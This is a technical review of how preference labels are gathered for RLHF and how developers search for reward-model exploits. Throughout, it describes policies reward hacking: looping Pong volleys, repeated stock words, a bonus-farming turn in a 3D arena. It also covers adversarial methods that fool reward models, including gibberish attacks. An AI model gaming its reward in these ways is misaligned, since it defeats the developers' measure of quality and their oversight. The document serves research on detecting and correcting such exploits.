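In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran the first direct test of passive collection in deep RLHF. They gathered every comparison at the start of training instead of throughout it, using 700 labels from a simulated rater on the robotics tasks and about 5,500 on the Atari games. This variant performed poorly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during reinforcement learning, not just before it.

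Passive collection was at its weakest in this test because an untrained policy moves more or less at random, so early clips contain few of the situations that a skilled player will face. A language model can already write competent answers when RLHF begins, so a dataset of those answers covers much more of what the trained policy will produce.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine Atari games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons collected throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original method on any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where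 it found loopholes in the reward model and its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed.

The experiment shows that labels gathered while one policy trained may not protect the next policy, which can take a different path. It doesn't compare passive with online collection, because the frozen reward models had learned from online labels. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney and colleagues (2023) study the same problem with new policies, which they call relearning failure. They warn that researchers miss it when they evaluate only the policy that trained alongside the reward model.

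Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. During online collection, raters saw clips sampled uniformly at random from recent play. In the games they tested, online collection was enough to keep exploits from persisting, without a selection rule or a deliberate search for exploits.

Ziegler and colleagues made the closest early comparison for language models. On two style tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way, they trained one policy passively, with 5,000 labels on the original model's text, and another with 5,000 labels collected online. Raters had no clear preference, choosing the passive version in 50% of comparisons on cheerfulness and 48% on descriptiveness. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts (71% in the paper's introduction) and 65% of news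 articles. The passive version often produced inaccurate summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tie on style may be because style needs very little data. Language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples, so a reward model may judge cheerfulness correctly even in text unlike anything in its training set. Accuracy in a summary is harder to learn, and a policy has more ways to fake it. The tie can't be due to the policies staying very close to the original model, because their KL divergences on the style tasks were 6 and 10.

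The summarisation result is less certain than it looks. Each version was trained only once, and results varied enough between runs that the online Reddit model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The raters' judgements were also unreliable. They preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, apparently in part because the model copied whole sentences and some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

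### What passive collection does better

Ziegler and colleagues partly blame online collection for their failure to notice the copying. Labels went into training soon after they were collected, so a careless rater's labels might already have shaped the reward model by the time quality checks identified the rater. Often nobody detected a drop in quality until the run was over. The software was also harder to build, because collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all ran together, and a bug in one stopped the others. They often had to switch temporarily to a fixed dataset to debug an online run.

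A passive dataset avoids these problems. Developers can check it, discard bad labels and send doubtful pairs to a second rater before training begins. They can then use it for many reward models and compare them on the same held-out labels. For future work, Ziegler and colleagues recommended a compromise in which developers collect a batch of labels, train the policy against a frozen reward model, and then collect the next batch from that policy. This allows time for quality control between batches, and it is the loop described earlier without the deliberate search for exploits.

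A large amount of passive data can also make up for its lower relevance. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 responses from other models to the same number from the policy's own base model did not improve a Bradley–Terry reward model. But they point out that other teams have trained successful reward models on as many as 20 million samples of such data. This is less practical in specialised fields such as medicine, where large datasets are hard to find.

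The strongest argument for passive labels is that, if a lightly optimised policy is good enough, exploits that appear only under heavy optimisation are not worth labelling. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is statistically optimal by win rate, meaning how often a method's output wins a pairwise comparison. The proof requires only minimal conditions on the reference policy and the reward model. Best-of-n remains open to reward hacking, but they propose a variant that provably prevents this.

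Developers can also steer away from unfamiliar responses without collecting more labels. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then subtracted the network's prediction error from each answer's score. On the mathematics problems, this raised accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. Ignoring the score and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 80.3%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding unusual answers. They prefer this approach to repairing the reward model because they think nobody can list every way of exploiting one. But the penalty also lowers the scores of answers that are unusual because they are unusually good, which are the answers further optimisation is supposed to find.

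Even light optimisation needs some labels on optimised behaviour, because the reward model's score keeps rising after quality has peaked and so can't be used to decide when to stop. Detecting the drop in quality takes far fewer labels than training the reward model. In the mathematics experiment, checking about 500 chosen answers at each pool size would usually have detected the fall from 79.3% to 71.5%.

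## How is a policy made to find exploits that a rater can judge?

A search for exploits must find behaviour that the reward model overrates and that is clear enough for a person to judge. These aims often conflict because overrated behaviour tends to be unusual. The further the search moves from the policy's normal behaviour, the more likely it is to return something unintelligible or irrelevant.

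### Drawing more samples

The weakest search is best-of-n sampling, in which developers send the rater the highest-scoring of n responses from the current policy.

A short calculation gives the distance that this moves from the policy's usual behaviour. Suppose there are no tied scores, and let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws can win and the other n − 1 must score lower. Best-of-n therefore makes a response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the policy. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so the average logarithm of this ratio is

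KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence is 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n Gao and colleagues tried. Once n is large, raising it by one unit takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Best-of-n can return only responses it samples, so with n = 1,000 it will find a one-in-a-million exploit on about one prompt in a thousand. But its responses all come from the policy's normal output, so a rater can usually read them.

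### Training past the peak

Reinforcement learning can make a rare response common. Suppose the reference policy gives a response one time in a million. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy would give it a little over half the time if it scored 1.4 points above every alternative. At β = 0.01, a lead of 0.14 points would be enough, so weakening the KL penalty widens the search for exploits.

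Training reinforces only what the policy has sampled, so it may never find an exploit that the policy has no tendency to produce. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by planting known flaws in a language-model judge. It used two datasets and four flaws, which concerned word choice, format, tone and self-praise. Policies learned to exploit the word-choice and self-praise flaws on both datasets, but they did not exploit the planted flaw in two of the eight combinations of flaw and dataset. The paper suggests that the behaviour was rare in those two cases and that the policy might have needed far more training to discover it.

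Overtraining a policy also yields relatively few exploits. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and asked their four judges to compare the outputs with ordinary responses. Across three reward models, the judges rated the overtrained policy's response as worse in only 18% to 24% of pairs, so raters would judge between four and six pairs for each exploit they found. In a parallel experiment with a simulated rater, many of the overtrained policy's responses were good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

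The exploits may also be nearly identical. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and short stories. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A hundred labels on such stories would teach the reward model little more than the first few.

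Habits like these are also hard to judge from a single pair. Baldo and colleagues point out that a reply beginning with "Okay" is fine, and that the problem arises only when most replies do. A rater who sees one such reply has no reason to reject it. For a rater to label this fault, developers would have to show responses to several prompts together.

### Building trajectories in a learned simulator

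*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), a search that can show the rater behaviour the current policy would never produce.

The method starts with random exploration of the environment. From these recordings, developers train a model of the starting states and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together the two act as a learned simulator, and they also give the probability p(τ) of any trajectory τ. The search then looks for the trajectory that maximises

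J(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

where J is the selection rule and λ sets the weight on realism. The reward model and the simulator are both differentiable, so the search can improve a trajectory by following the gradient instead of waiting for a good one to turn up in a sample. The rater labels each step of the result as good, unsafe or neutral. The loop repeats until the rater is satisfied. A planner then uses the simulator and the finished reward model to choose actions, and serves as the policy.

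Ideally, J would measure how much labelling the trajectory would improve the final policy. This is intractable to compute, so Reddy and colleagues used four substitutes and generated one query from each in every round.

| Objective | What the search looks for | Purpose of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model scores highest | Expose states that it wrongly considers good |
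| Lowest predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model scores lowest | Add examples of unsafe states, which ordinary data may lack |
| Most uncertainty | Behaviour on which four reward networks disagree most | Change the model's predictions |
| Most novelty | Behaviour far from everything labelled so far | Cover new ground while uncertainty estimates are still poor |

The first objective is exploit search as defined earlier.

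The experiments tested ReQueST in three domains, always with simulated raters. The first was recognising handwritten digits, with only 5 to 9 in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the test environment. This task has no sequence of actions, so the experiment used only the uncertainty and novelty objectives. In the second, a point had to move across a square to a goal without entering a trap. The third was Car Racing, a video game in which the policy receives an image of the track and must drive onto new stretches of road without leaving the road.

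ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as that of either of two methods that collected trajectories in the training environment. One method used a policy that maximised the current reward model, as in online RLHF, and the other used random actions.

### A fault that the policy does not reach

The navigation task shows why a search might have to go beyond the policy's own behaviour. In training, the point started in the lower left, near the goal, but in the test it started in the upper right, with the trap between it and the goal. Neither the reward-maximising policy nor the random one ever succeeded in this test.

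Both policies failed because they rarely visited the trap during training, so the rater had no chance to label it. The early data contained neutral states near the start and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these that going even further up and to the right was good, and online collection did not correct this mistake.

ReQueST's first queries for the highest predicted reward landed in the upper right corner, where this mistake was largest, and the simulated rater labelled them neutral. After a few more queries, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal and the low-reward queries inside the trap. The false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good, fell to a low level, well below that of either baseline. The final reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and the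 resulting policy never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models classified no unsafe states as unsafe, and their policies failed in 75% of test runs.

This advantage depended on the change of starting point, which Reddy and colleagues introduced deliberately. When they tested the same methods in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines on digits and navigation, and sometimes worse. Labels on real trajectories from that environment were more useful than labels on synthetic ones. Apart from heavier optimisation, then, the main reason to look for distant exploits is that the policy may face new situations.

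### Realistic or informative queries

Reddy and colleagues varied λ to see how realistic the queries should be. Setting λ = 0 ignores realism, while the setting they write as λ = ∞ requires each state to follow from the previous one according to the simulator.

In the navigation task, λ = 0, which allows unrealistic queries, worked, but λ = ∞, which allows only realistic ones, did not. Each query was a single step from the starting point, and the maximum speed was one hundredth of the width of the square. A realistic query could therefore show the rater only points right beside the start, whereas an unrealistic one could show any point, including one in the trap. Reddy and colleagues set up this comparison as a sanity check and knew which setting should do better, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often unrealistic queries help.

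In Car Racing, fully realistic queries worked best because the training and test environments were the same, so labels on states outside the normal range did little to help the policy. Even at high values of λ, the search also returned incomprehensible trajectories until Reddy and colleagues started each one from a real game state and restricted it in other ways. For digits, an intermediate value of λ was best.

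The navigation queries were physically impossible but easy to judge, since anyone can see whether a point is inside a trap. In Car Racing, an unrealistic image could make it unclear whether the car was on the road. Reddy and colleagues expected people to struggle with such images, but they used simulated raters, so the experiment did not test this.

### What each objective contributed

Reddy and colleagues removed the objectives one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the uncertainty queries lowered performance on digits and in navigation. Without the novelty queries, performance on digits was worse at first but better later, because those queries kept producing similar-looking images. In Car Racing, performance fell most without the queries for the lowest predicted reward, which had supplied most of the examples of driving off the road.

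Removing the highest-reward queries made no difference in navigation, even though those queries had exposed the false reward in the upper right corner. This is only weak evidence against exploit search, because the other three objectives could have covered the same corner, and the novelty queries did drift towards the corners of the map. The evidence is also weak because the experiment measured the reward model's accuracy on states spread evenly over the whole map. A small region of false reward hardly affects that accuracy, but a policy may head straight for it.

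Some of the benefit came from the simulator, regardless of which objective guided the search. Reddy and colleagues also tried showing the rater random samples from the simulator. This did much worse than ReQueST in Car Racing, but on the other two tasks the reward model still learned, though more slowly than with ReQueST.

### A test with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried ReQueST with human raters. The policy saw a 3D arena in first person and had to collect up to three apples. In one version it could fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it had to avoid touching two red blocks that transmitted its reward.

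Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas to provide data for the simulator, while rating took only 10 hours. The rater watched short simulated clips and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the policy was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions. Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward model on these curves and then generated 200 more clips, half optimised for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest.

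In the version with the edge, the final policy collected two apples on average. A policy that moved at random collected one and fell off in about half of its attempts. Conventional reinforcement learning, with access to the true reward, learned to collect all three but fell more than 900 times in the process. ReQueST reduced unsafe incidents by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. The incidents that remained in training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

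These results show that people can give useful labels on synthetic trajectories, but it is unclear how much the search for high and low rewards contributed, because Rahtz and colleagues did not compare the 200 optimised clips with 200 more random ones. When they trained reward models on fractions of the combined set, performance levelled off at about 250 clips, so the later labels may have added little.

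Unclear clips were a recurring problem. In some, the apples flickered in and out of view, and in others the scene became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a reward of zero when a clip was too blurred to follow, and to assume an apple was absent if they were unsure. A zero corrects a reward model that scored a blurred clip highly, but the error comes from a defect in the simulator, so the model learns little about the task from the correction.

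The finished policy still had an exploit, in a part of the reward that the search had left out. Rahtz and colleagues had added a hand-written bonus of 100 points, which the policy received when the predicted reward rose to 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 within 15 steps. They meant this to detect an apple disappearing as the policy ate it, but the policy could also collect the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The search for clips had maximised only the learned reward, so the bonus did not steer it towards this behaviour. To find such exploits, a search must optimise the complete reward that the policy will receive.

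### A second reward model as a guide

With language models, the search needs no learned simulator, because the policy writes the whole trajectory itself. The search still has to distinguish overrated responses from good ones, and Adv-RM uses a second reward model to do this.

Write R₁ for the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ for the score from the second one, with both rescaled to the same average and spread. If R₁ is above the starting model's average for the prompt, the searcher receives

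R₁ − w · R₂.

A response that misses the threshold receives a lower reward than any response that passes it. A response that passes earns its score under the target model minus w times its score under the second model. Bukharin and colleagues tried weights w of 8, 10 and 12. A large weight is important. Suppose one response scores 2 under the target model and −1 under the second model, while another scores 4 and 1. With w = 1, both earn 3, although the response that scores 4 and 1 may simply be good. With w = 10, they earn 12 and −6, so the searcher learns to produce the response that the second model scores low.

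A filter then keeps only responses that pass the threshold and score more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting model's average on R₁ − w·R₂. If the starting model's scores are normally distributed, about one in forty of its responses scores this high.

This strictness is necessary because mild disagreement is a poor sign of low quality. Using a simulated rater, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the disagreement measure and true quality on ordinary responses, but a correlation of −0.70 on the searcher's responses.

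In the same setting, an attack counted as a success if the target scored the response above average and the response's true score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts, compared with 3% for plain overtraining. Its success rate fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% with equal weights on the two models. Without the threshold it fell to zero, presumably because the searcher could then get a high reward from text that both models scored badly.

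The three leading reward models had different exploits. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the third rewarded text without punctuation. An exploit of one model rarely worked on another, so developers would need to run a new search for each reward model. All of these faults are obvious to a reader, although no person labelled the training pairs.

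Retraining on the exploits mainly made the reward model more robust. Policies trained against it kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in conventional RLHF, but in the simulated setting their best score was only slightly higher. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a related result for a combination of adversarial training methods. Policies trained on the resulting reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred their responses.

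### Steering a response as it is written

Adv-RM needs a full run of reinforcement learning to train its searcher. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), instead uses the reward model to steer the text directly. It takes a language model's five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), scores the unfinished response with each one added, and chooses a token based on that score and the token's probability. The scores are approximate because reward models are trained on complete responses.

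To find answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM takes a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers, and steers it towards high scores. To find underrated answers, it steers a model trained on the normal preferences towards low scores. The printed formula for this second search has the wrong sign on its fluency term, and would favour unlikely tokens if taken literally. REFORM labels each response as good or bad according to which language model wrote it, so no person judges it. It keeps only the responses that the reward model ranks in the wrong order relative to an existing answer.

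Searching for underrated answers is also useful, because optimising for high scores finds exploits but misses good answers that the reward model scores too low. A policy trained on that reward model will also avoid them.

Pathmanathan and Huang added about 4,250 generated pairs to one dataset of 42,537 comparisons. Across their experiments, the retrained reward models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but not to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on this dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

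The number of candidate tokens in REFORM plays much the same role as λ in ReQueST. With ten or more candidates instead of five, REFORM found more overrated answers, but the text became harder to read, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept five.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* drops the requirement that exploits be readable. It trains an attacker by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, and replaces each token the attacker writes with another from a fixed, scrambled list before the reward model sees the text. A reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark gave the resulting gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. The low score for random tokens shows that the gibberish scored highly because of the attacker's training, not because the reward model scores all nonsense highly.

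A rater could reject this gibberish at a glance. But a policy under an ordinary KL penalty would almost never write it, so the label may do nothing to prevent the exploits that such a policy would find. The paper suggests adversarial training on these examples as future work.

### Naming the flaw

Several projects from 2026 use language models to describe a reward model's faults in words. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores on 50 pairs of responses and reduced them to six suspected exploits, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on examples of these faults made three reward models more robust to superficial cues and largely preserved their general accuracy.

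Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, looks for faults while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 responses and their reward-model scores, and may propose one new behaviour to penalise. A smaller model checks every later response for the listed behaviours and subtracts half a point for each one it finds. In counselling, when the policy trained on the reward model alone, its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

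A written description can cover faults that are hard to see in one pair, such as the repeated "Okay", because the language model reads many responses together. With the description, human raters would also know what to look for, and developers could collect varied examples instead of near-copies of one exploit. But Dynalize can describe only faults that already appear in the policy's responses, so it still relies on training to produce them.

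Such descriptions are far from complete. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still favoured length, sycophancy and overconfidence, which researchers had been trying to remove for years. They also found new biases towards the writing styles of particular models and the order of answers.

### Labelling exploits without people

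Automatic labels save more rating time on larger datasets. At one minute per pair, a person could label the roughly 1,000 exploits from a round of Adv-RM in about 17 hours, which is little compared with the 672 GPU-hours the method already takes. Labelling the roughly 15,000 pairs that Baldo and colleagues built would take 250 hours at the same speed. That could be a serious expense in a specialised field such as clinical counselling, where raters need professional training.

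The main risk is that automatic labelling will penalise unusual but good answers. Suppose the searcher finds a correct solution by an unfamiliar method, and the target reward model rightly scores it high but the second model wrongly scores it low. If the scores differ enough to pass the filter, Adv-RM treats the solution as an exploit and makes it the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half always comes from the starting model, so repeated mistakes of this kind would train the reward model to favour what the starting model already does. A rater who understood the solution would confirm the high score.

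REFORM has a different weakness, because its labels reflect only one aspect of quality. In one example, the prompt asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution, and the response is a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. The reward model scores the refusal at −1.2 and a compliant answer at 2.1, so REFORM treats the refusal as underrated. A rater concerned only with harm would agree, but many such pairs could also train the reward model not to penalise garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the policy will not write garbled text as long as the KL penalty or the sampling method keeps it close to a fluent base model. This protection weakens with heavier optimisation.

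A language model could judge the pairs instead, but it may share the reward model's blind spots. When Adv-RM attacked the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, human judges confirmed 83% of the exploits, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Part of this gap may be due to a stricter rule for the language models, whose verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. But Llama 405B confirmed 99% and 82% of the exploits of the other two reward models under the same rule, so it had particular trouble with the exploits of a model from its own family. Language-model judges also have biases of their own, and *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for them.

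Automatic labels can also reward exploits that nobody has identified. In each of their 15,000 pairs, Baldo and colleagues chose as the preferred response one that triggered no known penalty and that the original reward model scored in its top quarter. Any unknown exploit among those responses would therefore be labelled as good behaviour. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 original ones, and the next policy exploited it too, mostly in new ways. The choice of preferred responses may have contributed, but they did not test this.

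If having people label every pair is too expensive, developers can have them check a sample. The human evaluation of Adv-RM used 50 pairs for each method and reward model, which gave a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points for most of the results. That was precise enough to distinguish the reward model with a success rate of 100% from the one with 79%. Developers would have good reason to send all of the second model's pairs to raters.

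## Should raters see the highest-scoring behaviour or the behaviour the model is least sure about?

Exploit search shows raters the highest-scoring trajectories, so it corrects the reward model's overestimates but rarely its underestimates. A good trajectory that the reward model scores too low may never reach a rater.

The usual alternative is to send raters the trajectories with the most uncertain scores. Developers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same labels from different random weights. The models should agree where the labels determine the score, but may extrapolate differently elsewhere. Selecting by uncertainty can find underrated behaviour if the models disagree about it, but it can miss an exploit that they all overrate.

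The table shows how three reward models might score three answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Informed rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | **6.0** | 0.1 | 1 |
| Plain | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Unusual | 5.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | **3.0** | 7 |

The highest-score rule selects the padded answer. Suppose a rater compares it with the plain answer and prefers the plain one, and retraining moves the padded answer to the bottom of the ranking. The policy switches to the plain answer, and quality rises from 1 to 4. If the raters are satisfied with that, the loop stops, and nobody discovers that the unusual answer is worth 7.

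The uncertainty rule selects the unusual answer. The rater prefers it to the plain one, and retraining raises its score above 4. Unless its score passes 6, the policy keeps producing the padded answer, and quality stays at 1. In this example, the exploit label improves quality immediately, but the policy can't reach the best answer without a label on the unusual one.

### Errors that all the models share

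The error of reward model i on a trajectory is c + eᵢ, where c is common to the whole ensemble and eᵢ is specific to that model. Adding the same number to every score leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so disagreement depends only on the specific errors. For the padded answer, c is about 5 and the models still agree almost perfectly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of automated judges, where a shared error shifts the panel's average, which a search can exploit, but does not affect the disagreement.

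A larger ensemble doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses policies trained on the average score of n reward models. If the models' errors cancel out on average, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable shrinks as 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training instead converges on the policy that is best according to the biased average.

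*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward model ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because in some cases all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining is expensive, so most ensembles used for choosing queries have members that differ only in fine-tuning.

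*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics problems with an ensemble of evaluators as the reward. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy appeared to have found strategies that exploited more than one evaluator. The experiment did not use the ensemble to choose queries, but a rule that chose them by disagreement between evaluators could also miss such strategies.

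### How informative would a comparison be?

Since raters compare two trajectories at a time, many selection rules evaluate pairs. One common rule uses each model z in the ensemble to predict the rater's choice between responses y and y′, and selects the pair with the largest

Var_z [P(rater prefers y to y′ | z)].

In the table, the three models predict a 31%, 88% and 99% chance that the plain answer beats the unusual one, a variance of 0.13. For the padded answer against the plain one, they predict 87%, 88% and 89%, a variance of 0.0001. The rule therefore sends the plain and unusual answers to the rater and leaves out the padded answer, which is the exploit. It also avoids pairs of answers that have the same meaning but slightly different wording, because every model gives these a probability close to 50%.

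Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, offers a rule that needs no ensemble. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, fitting the Bradley–Terry model then amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. If z is that difference and p is the predicted probability that the rater chooses the first response, each comparison adds

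p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of this matrix, and so makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that a good query needs both a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome, since p(1 − p) is greatest when p is one half.

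Preferring comparisons with uncertain outcomes can divert labels from exploits. The earlier example used a reward model with weights of 1 on quality and 1 on length, and the answers A (quality 2, length 2), B (quality 0, length 12) and C (quality 1, length 8). All the passive pairs differed by (1, 1), so they alone give a determinant of zero. The table shows the determinant after adding one new comparison, up to a factor common to all rows.

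| New comparison | Difference in quality and length | Predicted chance that the longer answer wins | Determinant without p(1 − p) | Determinant with p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | (−2, 10) | 99.97% | **144** | 0.05 |
| C and A | (−1, 6) | 99.3% | 49 | 0.33 |
| B and C | (−1, 4) | 95.3% | 25 | **1.13** |

The D-optimal rule chooses B and C, the pair that gave the weaker correction in the original example. It ranks the comparison between the exploit B and the good answer A last, because the factor p(1 − p) in its formula is close to zero when the predicted probability p is 99.97%. Some designs drop this factor and would choose B and A here. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that such designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal. That is true if p is roughly right, but here p comes from the reward model that the label is supposed to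 correct.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, go further in favouring close comparisons. They want the reward model to rank every pair correctly, which requires only the sign of the score difference. If the confidence interval for that difference is wide but lies entirely above zero, another label on the pair is unnecessary. Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

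half the width of the interval − |estimated score difference|.

To show the benefit, they construct a problem with d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small true difference ε and the others have a difference of 1. The number of labels needed grows like d/ε² for a rule that uses only the width of the interval, and like d + 1/ε² for their rule. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

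The saving depends on valid intervals, which in their analysis require a reward model that can represent the true preferences. If the model can't, an exploit may have a narrow interval far from zero and be shown to raters last. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate ranking of pairs affects the policy developers eventually train.

### Conflict with the starting policy

A selection rule can also compare the reward model with the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, sample several responses to a prompt and calculate a conflict score for each one:

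PACS(x, y) = | (r(x, y) − μ_r)/σ_r − (log π(y|x) − μ_π)/σ_π |.

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the starting policy, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations over the sampled responses. A response with a score two standard deviations above average and a log-probability one standard deviation below average gets a conflict score of 3.

The conflict score is high when the reward model gives a high score to an unlikely response, which could be an exploit, or a low score to a likely one, which could be an underestimate. Liu and colleagues give an example of each. The reward model had not learned about environmental harm, and it gave 3.91 to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. When a user asked how to trick military recruits, it gave −3.69 to a reply that recruits should understand the dangers and give their consent.

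This rule misses exploits that the starting policy already produces often, because they get both a high reward and a high probability. It also tends to flag long, high-scoring responses as conflicts, whether or not they are good, because a response's total log-probability falls as it gets longer.

Liu and colleagues used a policy with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 1 billion. For the safety task, they deliberately trained the two on mostly different categories of harm. Larger models provided the labels in place of human raters. The control used the same number of randomly chosen responses. With the strictest threshold for conflict, the final policy's average score on the safety task, where lower is safer, was −2.90 with labels on selected responses and −0.64 with labels on random ones. On helpfulness, where higher is better, it scored 3.36 with selected responses and 1.03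 with random ones.

These are averages over test prompts, so they don't show how many exploits remained. Oddly, the random control on the safety task improved from 2.27 to −0.64 as the threshold rose, even though a stricter threshold means fewer labels. The choice of responses can't explain this, so some other part of the training must have had a large effect.

### Labels that the policy cannot use

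The behaviour the reward model is least sure about may be behaviour the policy will never produce. Hu, Li and colleagues showed this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. They used PEBBLE, a popular method that stores the agent's past behaviour, and had it send raters the stored clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. These clips typically came from places the current policy no longer visited. Labelling them may have improved the reward model overall, but it did little to help train the policy.

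Hu and colleagues replaced this rule with a random choice among the most recent trajectories. They tested this and two other changes together on six simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. With the same number of labels from a simulated rater, their method learned faster than PEBBLE and a later method, which both selected clips by disagreement, though the two other changes account for part of this advantage. In a more direct test of the selection rule, they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole history instead of recent behaviour, and performance declined.

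These tests measured the true reward or the success rate, which are also measures of average quality. The problem also depends on having old or synthetic behaviour to choose from. Hu and colleagues note that it doesn't arise in methods that query only the current policy's behaviour, as RLHF for language models often does.

Exploit search can also find behaviour far from what the policy does now. But training will move the policy towards the highest-scoring behaviour if the policy can reach it, so a rater's label on that behaviour is likely to matter later.

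### When the current policy explores enough

The standard way to find underrated options is optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated value. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the unusual answer in the first table would score 8.0 and the padded one 6.2, so an optimistic policy would try the unusual answer first. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF can work without such a bonus.

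Their proof relies on the KL penalty. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η be 1/β, the inverse of the penalty's coefficient. Whatever the reward model, the optimal policy then satisfies

exp(−η) ≤ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(η).

Because of the KL penalty, any response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, however low its score. Without the penalty, the optimal policy could drop every response except the highest-scoring one, and raters would then not see an underrated answer and could not correct its score.

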